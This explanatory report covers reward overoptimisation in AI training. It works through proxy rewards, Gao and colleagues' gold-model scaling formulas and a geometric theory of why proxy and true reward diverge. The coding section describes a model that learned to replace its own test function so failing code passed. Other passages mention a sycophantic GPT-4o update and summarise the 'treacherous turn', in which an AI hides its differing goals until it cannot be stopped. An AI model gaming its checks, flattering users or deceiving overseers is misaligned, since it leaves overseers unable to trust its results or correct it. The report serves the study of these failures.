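# Early agreement between proxy reward and intended objective in AI training, and what it tells overseers

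## What is a proxy reward, and what does an overseer see early in training?

A proxy reward is a measurable score that developers train an AI system to raise because they cannot fully measure what they want from it. What they want is the intended objective, which might be a helpful answer, an accurate summary or a program that works. The score might come from a model that predicts human ratings, a second AI system that acts as judge, or automated tests. Early in training, the score and performance on the intended objective usually improve together, a period called early agreement in this report. With further training, the score can keep rising while performance on the intended objective stalls and then gets worse. The overseer, meaning the people or tools that judge whether training is producing the intended behaviour, has to decide how far to trust the score using only results from early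 in training.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is the true worth of output y given prompt x and r̃ is the proxy reward. A gap alone does no harm. A proxy that scored every output exactly two points below its true worth would still rank them all correctly, so training on it would favour the same outputs. Problems start when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one.

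### A model that writes summaries

For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their intended objective was a summary that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary. No formula computes how well a summary does this, so they paid people to compare pairs of summaries and pick the better one, and released 64,832 of these comparisons.

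They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number, the proxy reward, for a post and its summary. Training fits the model so that the difference between two summaries' scores equals the log odds that a person would choose the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1.

The model that writes the summaries is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. It started as a copy of a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Training then ran in a loop:

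1. Sample. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, 256 at a time for the larger of the two models. Each sampled summary is a rollout.
2. Score. The reward model gives each finished rollout one number.
3. Shift. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.
4. Repeat, now sampling from the adjusted policy.

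One run lasted a million rollouts, or nearly 4,000 rounds at that batch size. Developers usually save copies of the policy during a run, called checkpoints, so that they can test an earlier version or go back to it. The reward model does not change during a run. Stiennon and colleagues collected new comparisons from later policies and trained new reward models on them, but they did this in a slower, outer loop that involved people.

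A further quantity keeps track of how far the policy has travelled. The KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) compares the trained policy π with the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates it with a new policy that draws from the old one until an output lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw from the old policy lands in that set. If that probability is one in a thousand, the new policy has moved about 6.9 nats from the old one.

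Stiennon and colleagues also built this distance into the reward. What the policy actually maximised was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the price of moving away. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it holds the summaries near the kind that the reward model saw in its own training. With β at 0.05, their larger final policy ended about 14 nats from its start, so it was paying an average penalty of roughly 0.7. On the reward model's scale that is a lead worth odds of two to one, which is a real cost but a long way from a wall.

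### Two ways to raise a score

The loop above is reinforcement learning, in which each round changes the policy's parameters, starting from where the last round ended. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the parameters unchanged. The developer draws n outputs from the starting policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues describe the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

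An advantage of best-of-n is that a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives how far it moves the output distribution from its starting point. Choosing among 8 summaries moves the distribution 1.2 nats, among 64 moves it 3.2, and among 512 only 5.2. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of n, larger shifts quickly become impractical. Moving 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every answer. Developers who want to optimize further use reinforcement learning.

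KL divergence, measured in nats, works well for comparing policies produced by the same method but poorly for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy from the previous step. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. It works better to compare policies at equal proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers rated best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally at a given average score, even though the reinforcement-learning policy had moved farther from the starting policy.

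### The curves an overseer has

Recording the proxy reward and the KL divergence during a run takes almost no extra work, because training has to compute both anyway. An overseer of the summariser could plot both at each of those 4,000 rounds.

Training produces no such curve for the intended objective. Someone has to read a checkpoint's summaries to find out whether they are better. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of labeler hours to produce their training data and a good deal of researcher time to check it, and most comparisons still got only one person's opinion. Those opinions were noisy, with labelers agreeing with each other 72% of the time in the training data, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time on a subset they judged. Taking the majority opinion of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but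 tripled the cost of labeling.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If labelers compare 100 of a checkpoint's summaries with reference summaries, the preference rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes about 2,500 comparisons. An error of five points hardly matters when gains are large. Labelers preferred the smaller of the two summarisers to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. But a decline that has just begun is only a point or two, which is too small to detect with a handful of spot checks.

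Labelers' standards may also shift over months of work. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison, between the imitation model and reference summaries, in most batches, and the preference rate stayed roughly constant. An earlier summarisation project had a worse problem, because its labelers were content with summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Human ratings are closer to the intended objective than a reward model is, but they still only approximate it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

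To plot the intended objective alongside the proxy, researchers need a stand-in for it. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained the policy against only one of the smaller models, which served as the proxy. The large model's score is the gold reward, a more trusted score that stands in for the intended objective in an experiment and is never used directly to train the policy. Because the gold reward is as easy to compute as the proxy, the experimenters can plot both for the whole run, whereas an overseer of a commercial system has no gold reward to plot. The set-up is less realistic than training on human labels because it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

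In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Drawing on the company's post-mortem, Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback that offline benchmarks had looked good and users in trials had preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but no deployment test tracked flattery, so OpenAI had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the good results.

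### Overoptimisation is different from overfitting

Overfitting is one familiar way that a rising score can be misleading. The model memorises its training examples, so its score on them improves while its score on new examples gets worse. The standard defence is to hold some data back from training and test the model on it.

That defence does not work against overoptimisation, which means raising the proxy reward beyond the turning point, the amount of optimisation at which the gold reward peaks and begins to fall. *Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, distinguishes this from overfitting. In overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimisation the model improves at the proxy even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the goal.

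Stiennon and colleagues printed outputs from a summariser that they had optimised much too far, to about 250 nats. Its summaries of posts about taking up gymnastics, a broken fridge and a roommate's rent all follow the same pattern. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, and the text ends in a misspelt plea containing "pls". Each summary still keeps the rough gist of its post. The policy has learned a pattern it can apply to any post, rather than memorising particular ones. Testing it on a held-out tenth of the posts would therefore not reveal the problem, because the pattern would score well on those too.

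When labelers made small improvements to summaries, the larger of the two main reward models scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people making the same choice. It also transferred to news articles, which it was not trained on, and agreed with labelers there about as often as they agreed with each other. However, it was biased toward longer summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, it favoured the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This model would pass a check on average accuracy, but optimising a policy against it rewards the policy for finding cases where the model is less accurate than average.

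Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation. This is right about the policy but less clearly right about the reward model, which often fails because the policy has started to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. That is a failure to generalise across outputs. Gao and colleagues go further and treat overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance everywhere. On either view, an overseer can detect overfitting by testing on fresh prompts, but needs a better measure of the outputs to detect overoptimisation.

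The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high proxy reward without achieving the intended objective. This isn't limited to learned reward models. Lambert also sees it in current training on coding and tool-using tasks, where models exploit the graders and test harnesses instead of solving the problem.

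### Two readings of early agreement

Wang and colleagues state as a general rule that, early in training, high proxy reward goes with real quality. The disagreement is over what an overseer may infer from this pattern.

Early agreement can be read as evidence that the proxy is sound. The developers chose a score, trained the system to increase it, and found that the results improved. On this reading, a bad score would have given bad results. The philosopher John Danaher stated a broader version of this argument as a "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe: rigorous testing in a constrained environment should establish that a system is safe before anyone releases it.

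On the other reading, a flawed proxy and a sound one would both produce the same encouraging early agreement, so an overseer cannot tell from it which one is in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early statement of this view in *Context disaster*, an undated entry in the online reference work Arbital. A context disaster occurs when a system behaves well while it is weak or confined, but the same decision process gives bad outcomes once it is stronger or freer. In the entry's deliberately simple example, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it discovers tickling, and after the programmers change its goal to rule that out, it discovers heroin. Yudkowsky attributes the new problems to the same decision system having new options, not to unstable development.

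Yudkowsky sorts the foreseeable causes into three classes:

- "More possibilities, more problems": the best option by the system's own criterion is also good for people when the choice is narrow, and stops being so when the choice widens.
- "Treacherous turn": the system recognises that its preferences differ from its programmers' and behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it.
- "Revving into the red": heavier optimisation sends some part of the system down a strange path for any other reason.

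Yudkowsky argues against Danaher with the case of a stranger who promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man take ten billion from you. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't help you tell whether the stranger is an altruist or a con man, because both would hand them over.

That argument applies only to an agent clever enough to work out what its examiners hope to see, and only to what they can observe from outside. Yudkowsky allows that examiners might still catch the first intention to deceive in a record of the system's reasoning. The 2020 summariser was nowhere near that clever. Its failure fits the first class and involved no deceit. Further training led it to write kinds of text that the starting policy would almost never have written, and some of them scored well for bad reasons.

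## What do the learning curves show?

The summariser that ended its summaries with "pls" was the most heavily optimised of a series. Stiennon and colleagues trained the series against an earlier version of their reward model, giving each policy a different penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With heavier optimisation, human preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores tended to go with summaries that labelers liked less.

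This curve uses human judgement at every point, unlike most later ones. But each point is the end of a separate run, whereas an overseer normally follows one run from start to finish. The difference may be small, since Gao and colleagues later found that a KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did.

Stiennon and colleagues also raised scores by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, which moves the distribution 6.6 nats. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Optimising ROUGE stopped helping sooner than optimising any of the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference. ROUGE also predicted labelers' preferences poorly from the start, agreeing with them about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the model trained only to imitate people. Agreement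 was about 50%, the level expected by chance, when both came from a policy trained on human feedback.

### Two preference models from one dataset

Having people compare many checkpoints is slow and expensive, so Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a second reward model as a cheaper check. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with an AI assistant and chose between pairs of replies. The researchers split these comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model (which they call a preference model) on each half. They then trained policies against only one, the "train" model, and scored the policies during training with the other, the "test" model.

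The two scores agreed closely early in every run and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. With preference models of 52 billion parameters, agreement lasted for about 150,000 training samples. The researchers repeated the exercise with policies and preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models were harder to exploit.

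This is weaker evidence than the summarisation curve, because a gap between two scores does not show that quality declined. The gap shows that the policy had begun to earn reward from quirks of one half of the data. It cannot reveal a flaw that both halves share, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may fail in correlated ways. For example, their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Both halves of the data would contain that preference, so a policy could raise both scores by inventing web addresses.

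Crowdworkers also compared checkpoints of a run directly. The policies improved a great deal, but by less than the preference model predicted.

A single run can also be at different points on two curves. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. When the researchers separated the scores by type of prompt, the harmlessness score was near the top of the range in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score was well inside its range. An overseer who watched only the average score would have missed this difference. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness.

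Bai and colleagues also found that, early in training, the preference-model score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If training changes the policy by a small amount ε, reward usually changes in proportion to ε. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so it grows in proportion to ε², and its square root grows in proportion to ε. In later work, Gao and colleagues therefore measure distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, so a policy with a KL divergence of 9 nats is at distance 3.

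### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model to measure the whole curve. They trained proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, and kept another 10,000 for validation. The labels contained no noise, because the output with the higher gold score was always marked as better. The policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model, answered a broad range of written instructions. The researchers optimised it against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, and averaged the gold reward over many prompts.

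In both cases gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept rising. Individual questions varied a good deal around this average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, and again out of 1,000, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. An overseer who followed only this question would see quality rise, collapse and recover. The gold model is also fallible, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

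Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. The change with size was smooth enough for the researchers to predict the peak gold reward for a given size. Lambert writes that with larger reward models, gold reward starts to fall "later and more gently".

More comparison data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass that threshold. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss (their error on held-out comparisons) are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data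 they were trained on.

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although the larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from training. These results surprised them, since one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, and they warn that their trends may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

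### The formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would give gold reward R at distance d, counting the starting policy's reward as zero. Two simple ones fitted well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve and differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty in training. In each formula, α is the gain per unit of distance, and the term with β reduces that gain as distance grows. The reduction is proportional to distance for best-of-n but grows only with its logarithm for reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly.

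The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d\* = α/2β, with a peak gold reward of α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d\* = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak gold reward of βd\*.

Gold reward returns to its starting value when the bracket in the formula equals zero. This happens at d = α/β for best-of-n, which is twice the peak distance, and at d = exp(α/β) for reinforcement learning, which is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. Since KL divergence is the square of d, these points lie at 4 times and about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Beyond them, the policy is worse than the initial policy.

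Measuring distance as a share of the peak distance removes both coefficients, so each method has one standard curve:

| Distance, as a share of peak distance | Gold reward as a share of its peak, best-of-n | Gold reward as a share of its peak, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
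| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

Most of the gain comes early, and the top of each curve is fairly flat. Stopping at half the distance to the peak loses a quarter of the possible gain with best-of-n and about 15% with reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the later part, but they had already seen that part when they chose the formula.

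They had less success with the proxy reward curve, the only one of the two that an overseer can see. No formula they tried fitted it satisfactorily, and fits to the early part of the curve underestimated the proxy reward later on.

For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the formula reduces to R = α. According to the fitted curves, a policy 1 nat from its start has therefore gained the same gold reward whether its proxy has 3 million parameters or 3 billion, and the better proxy leads to more gold reward only at larger distances.

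### Why early data say little about the peak

It is hard to predict the turning point by fitting the best-of-n formula to the first part of a run, because β enters only through the term βd², which is tiny at short distances. At a tenth of the peak distance, βd is 5% of α, so gold reward is only 5% below the straight line αd. Even if an overseer knew α exactly, measuring gold reward only to within 5% would allow any β from zero to twice its true value. The turning point could be at as little as half its true distance, or it might not exist.

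Suppose the win rate in human comparisons stands in for gold reward, and a policy's outputs win 50% of comparisons at the start and would win 70% at the peak. At a tenth of the peak distance, the formula gives a win rate of 53.8%, while a straight line with no turning point gives 54.0%. Detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points requires a standard error of about 0.1 points, and therefore about 250,000 comparisons, almost four times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released from their whole project.

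The bend becomes easier to see as training proceeds. At half the peak distance, the same policy wins 65% of comparisons, when it would win 70% if the gain had continued in a straight line, and 2,500 comparisons would be enough to show the difference. By then the policy has already made three quarters of its maximum gain. Gao and colleagues predicted successfully, but over a much shorter range than an early overseer needs. Going from 6 to 10 nats increases d by about 30%, while going from a tenth of the peak distance to the peak increases it tenfold.

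The reinforcement-learning formula predicts best at long range but is unreliable at short distances, where an early overseer has data. It bends much more strongly there than the best-of-n formula. Between 5% and 10% of the peak distance, the gain per unit of distance falls by 17%, compared with about 2.6% for best-of-n. But Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably does not hold near the start, because its slope at the origin is infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, and found that it extrapolated substantially worse. At short distances log(1 + d) is also nearly equal to d, so this version is nearly the same as the best-of-n formula and its bend is just as hard to see.

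Small errors in β also matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because the location of the gold reward peak depends exponentially on α/β. If the ratio is 3, gold reward peaks at about 55 nats. If β is really 10% lower, the peak moves to about 106 nats. The same error in the best-of-n formula moves the peak by only 23%.

Chance differences between runs also make the task harder. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeats most settings with eight random seeds and plots the mean and standard deviation of gold reward at each KL divergence. It uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies as small as 70 million parameters. The overseer of a large commercial run usually has only one run.

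### The same shape without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods use no separate reward model. They train the policy directly on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing the proxy also removes overoptimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task, using three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of gold reward, they used each policy's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the reference summaries.

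With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the constraint was loose, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. This decline began within the first pass over the data, so repeated passes over the same examples cannot explain it. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula did. The two formulas predict different rates of deterioration after a policy's peak, but the evidence for choosing between them comes mainly from the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

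An overseer of this kind of training has even less to watch, since there is no rising proxy reward. The natural substitutes are the training loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking preferred outputs above rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither was strongly related to the win rate. Among models of the same size, higher ranking accuracy was not associated with better summaries.

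### A coding model that replaced its own tests

In the experiments described so far, the proxy was a learned model of preferences, and quality declined gradually. Much recent training uses programming problems with automated tests as the proxy, and the change can be more abrupt. In one recent experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. They deliberately left a loophole that the prompt didn't point out, which was that a solution could include its own run_tests() to replace the real one.

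A rollout counted as reward hacking if its code failed the real tests but passed the model's own version of them. Onset was the training step at which such rollouts outnumbered correct ones. Before training, the model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of cases, but every run reached onset within about 80 to 100 steps.

After 200 steps, the trained policies hacked on 79% of evaluation problems. In a further 14% they gave a correct solution but replaced the test function anyway. The researchers had varied the function's name in the evaluation, so the policies had not just memorised one name. Some of the replacement functions did nothing, and others checked only the easy examples in the problem statement. Policies trained the same way but without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. Late in some runs, policies that had been solving problems correctly while also replacing the tests began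 only replacing the tests, so they were losing some of their ability to solve the problems.

Each training step used 256 rollouts. At a rate of 0.09%, an attempt to hack occurs about once every four or five steps, so an overseer who read every rollout from the first step would most likely have found none. A formula fitted to average performance over the first few steps would have had almost no evidence of hacking to draw on. The loophole was artificial and the model was small, but the experimenters argue that the loophole is close to mistakes people make when they build coding environments.

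### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found this rise and fall with other kinds of proxy. In one of them, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators rated a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as better at step 79 than at the start. By step 158 the policy had declined severely, although its proxy reward had kept rising. There were only three measurements, so the peak could lie anywhere between the start and step 158.

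*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a grader checks an answer against. In a run on medical questions, proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72% and the gap had grown to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak, compared with about 3 points in the medical run, even though the method was the same. The gold scores came from different question sets than the ones used in training, so these declines combine overoptimisation with imperfect transfer to new questions.

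*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a larger reversal, using as its proxy a language model that reasons in writing before it judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the later policy would win about 72% of comparisons with the earlier one under the proxy's ratings, but only about 15% under the gold judge's. The paper cautions that this is a divergence from a reference judge, which does not establish that people would find the later outputs worse.

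Replacing the proxy partway through training does not necessarily change the shape. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers train a fresh reward model k times during a run. Assuming that each new model is as good as the last and that distances add up, gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

and the peak moves k times further out. Each new reward model, in other words, buys one more stretch of the same length. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes something similar in practice. A proxy trained only to predict an expert model's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps. Updating it brought it back into line with the expert, but the policy then overoptimised again within 200 steps, and this happened in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held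 up significantly better.

### Curves that level off

Gold reward does not always fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the best achievable gold reward to the amount of preference data, and states that performance past a certain point "can plateau or degrade". In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In the 2025 study with human evaluators, proxy reward and human ratings were both still rising at step 158 under the training method the study proposed.

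These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a curve that stops early can look like one that levels off. IPO generally kept policies closer to their starting point than the other methods under the same constraint, so its largest model may not have moved far enough to reach a turning point. The human ratings stop at step 158, so a later decline is possible.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of best-of-n and similar methods. Depending on the conditions, true reward under an imperfect proxy may improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. Early measurements can reveal the two cases that begin with a decline, but they cannot distinguish steady improvement from a rise that will later reverse, because true reward goes up at first in both.

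## Why do the proxy and the intended objective rise together at first?

In nearly all the experiments above, training on a flawed proxy made the policy better at first, though in principle it could have made the policy worse from the first step. Theorists have proposed several explanations, each with its own model of training and its own reason for the later fall. They all compare the proxy reward with a true reward, the score that a perfect measure of the intended objective would give.

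### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation for environments with a finite number of states and actions. A policy running in such an environment takes each action in each state with a certain frequency, where later steps count for less. Written as a list, these frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The policy's expected reward J is the sum, over every pair of a state and an action, of the frequency of that pair times its reward:

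J = η · R

Here η is the list of frequencies and R is the list of rewards. Because the formula is linear, each reward function corresponds to a direction in space, and a policy earns more reward the farther it lies in that direction.

Frequencies cannot be negative, and they have to fit the way the environment moves from state to state. These constraints confine all possible policies to a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies that never randomise. On a face, the policy has completely stopped taking some action in some state. Training then goes as follows:

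1. The policy starts inside the polytope, for example by choosing its actions at random.
2. Steepest ascent moves it in a straight line in the proxy's direction.
3. True reward changes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It rises at any angle below 90°. At 60° it rises half as fast as it would if training used the true reward itself.
4. The policy reaches a face and can go no farther in that direction. It turns and follows the face, in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.
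5. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, true reward falls while proxy reward continues to rise.

So when the angle is below 90°, the true reward can start to fall only after the path has met a face. The path usually meets several faces and turns at each one, and any of these turns may set it moving against the true reward. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next, as Karwowski and colleagues prove. The path therefore bends further from the proxy's own direction, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as training continues. Karwowski and colleagues assume steepest ascent throughout, and expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

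### Two proxies with the same early curves

Suppose an assistant receives equal numbers of factual and personal questions, and gives each one a short or a long answer. Let x be the share of factual questions that get a long answer, and y the share of personal questions that do. Each policy is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Training starts at the centre, where half the answers to each type of question are long. Users like long factual answers and dislike long personal ones, so let the true reward be 2x − y. The best policy is the corner where x = 1 and y = 0.

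Proxies A and B are both flawed. Proxy A is 0.4x − 2.2y, which puts far too much weight on keeping personal answers short. Proxy B is 2x + y, which favours long answers everywhere. Both are about 53° from the true reward, and their coefficients are scaled so that proxy reward also rises equally fast under both.

| Point in training | True reward, proxy A | True reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
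| After a distance of 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After a distance of 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| First edge of the square | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| End | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Up to a distance of 0.5, the two runs have identical curves for both proxy reward and true reward. Soon afterwards, the policy trained on A reaches the edge where no personal question gets a long answer. It then moves along that edge towards longer factual answers and ends at the best corner. The policy trained on B reaches the edge where every factual question already gets a long answer. Until then, training on B had lengthened both kinds of answer, and the benefit on factual questions was four times the harm on personal ones. After that, only the personal answers can get longer, so true reward falls.

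Proxy A's weights are wrong but have the right signs, which is enough to make it safe in a square, where each habit can change without affecting the other. In most environments, an action also affects which states come next, so the faces don't all meet at right angles. Karwowski and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in which one proxy is safe and another leads to a fall in the true reward. The unsafe proxy differs from the true reward in the same way as the safe one, but by twice as much.

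### A survey of small environments

To find out how often true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, some were branching trees, and others had up to 512 states with random transitions. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed the policy that each proxy produces at increasing levels of optimisation. Out of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop in true reward from its peak.

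This count includes any drop above zero, and small drops were much more common than large ones. In further experiments, proxies at a wider angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no detectable difference.

The survey shows that a rise followed by a fall can occur without a neural network, human raters or an unusual environment. It does not measure how likely this is when training a large language model. The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of angles the researchers used when drawing their proxies. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is not a random blend, and a language model can choose among far more outputs than these policies had actions. Most of the language-model experiments in the previous section showed a fall once researchers pushed optimisation far enough, but those researchers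 were looking for one.

### From small environments to language models

The geometric guarantee holds only until training reaches the first face of the polytope, and for a language model that distance may be very short. The model starts inside the polytope because it gives every possible output some probability. But it gives almost every long text a tiny probability, so it starts extremely close to a huge number of faces.

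Another argument does not depend on the distance to a face. Training with a KL penalty favours outputs in proportion to how likely the policy already was to write them. In theory, the best policy under the penalty gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(λr̃(y)), where π₀ is the starting policy, r̃ is the proxy reward and λ is 1/β, so a weaker penalty means a larger λ. Differentiating the average true reward r\* with respect to λ gives

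d/dλ E[r\*] = Cov(r\*, r̃)

where the covariance is over the outputs of the policy at that value of λ. At the start λ is zero, so the covariance is over the starting policy's own outputs. True reward therefore rises at first if the better outputs among those the policy already writes tend to get higher scores. Developers fit reward models to comparisons between outputs of much this kind, so even a mediocre reward model is likely to pass.

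Later in training, the policy produces different outputs, and the covariance over them may be smaller or have the opposite sign. In the summarisation experiments, for instance, ROUGE did somewhat better than chance on the imitation model's summaries, but no better than chance on those of a policy trained on human feedback.

### When the error is only noise

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four reasons the relation between proxy and true reward can break down, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

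Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. It arises whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a proxy X̂ that equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. Among outputs with proxy reward x̂, the average true reward is

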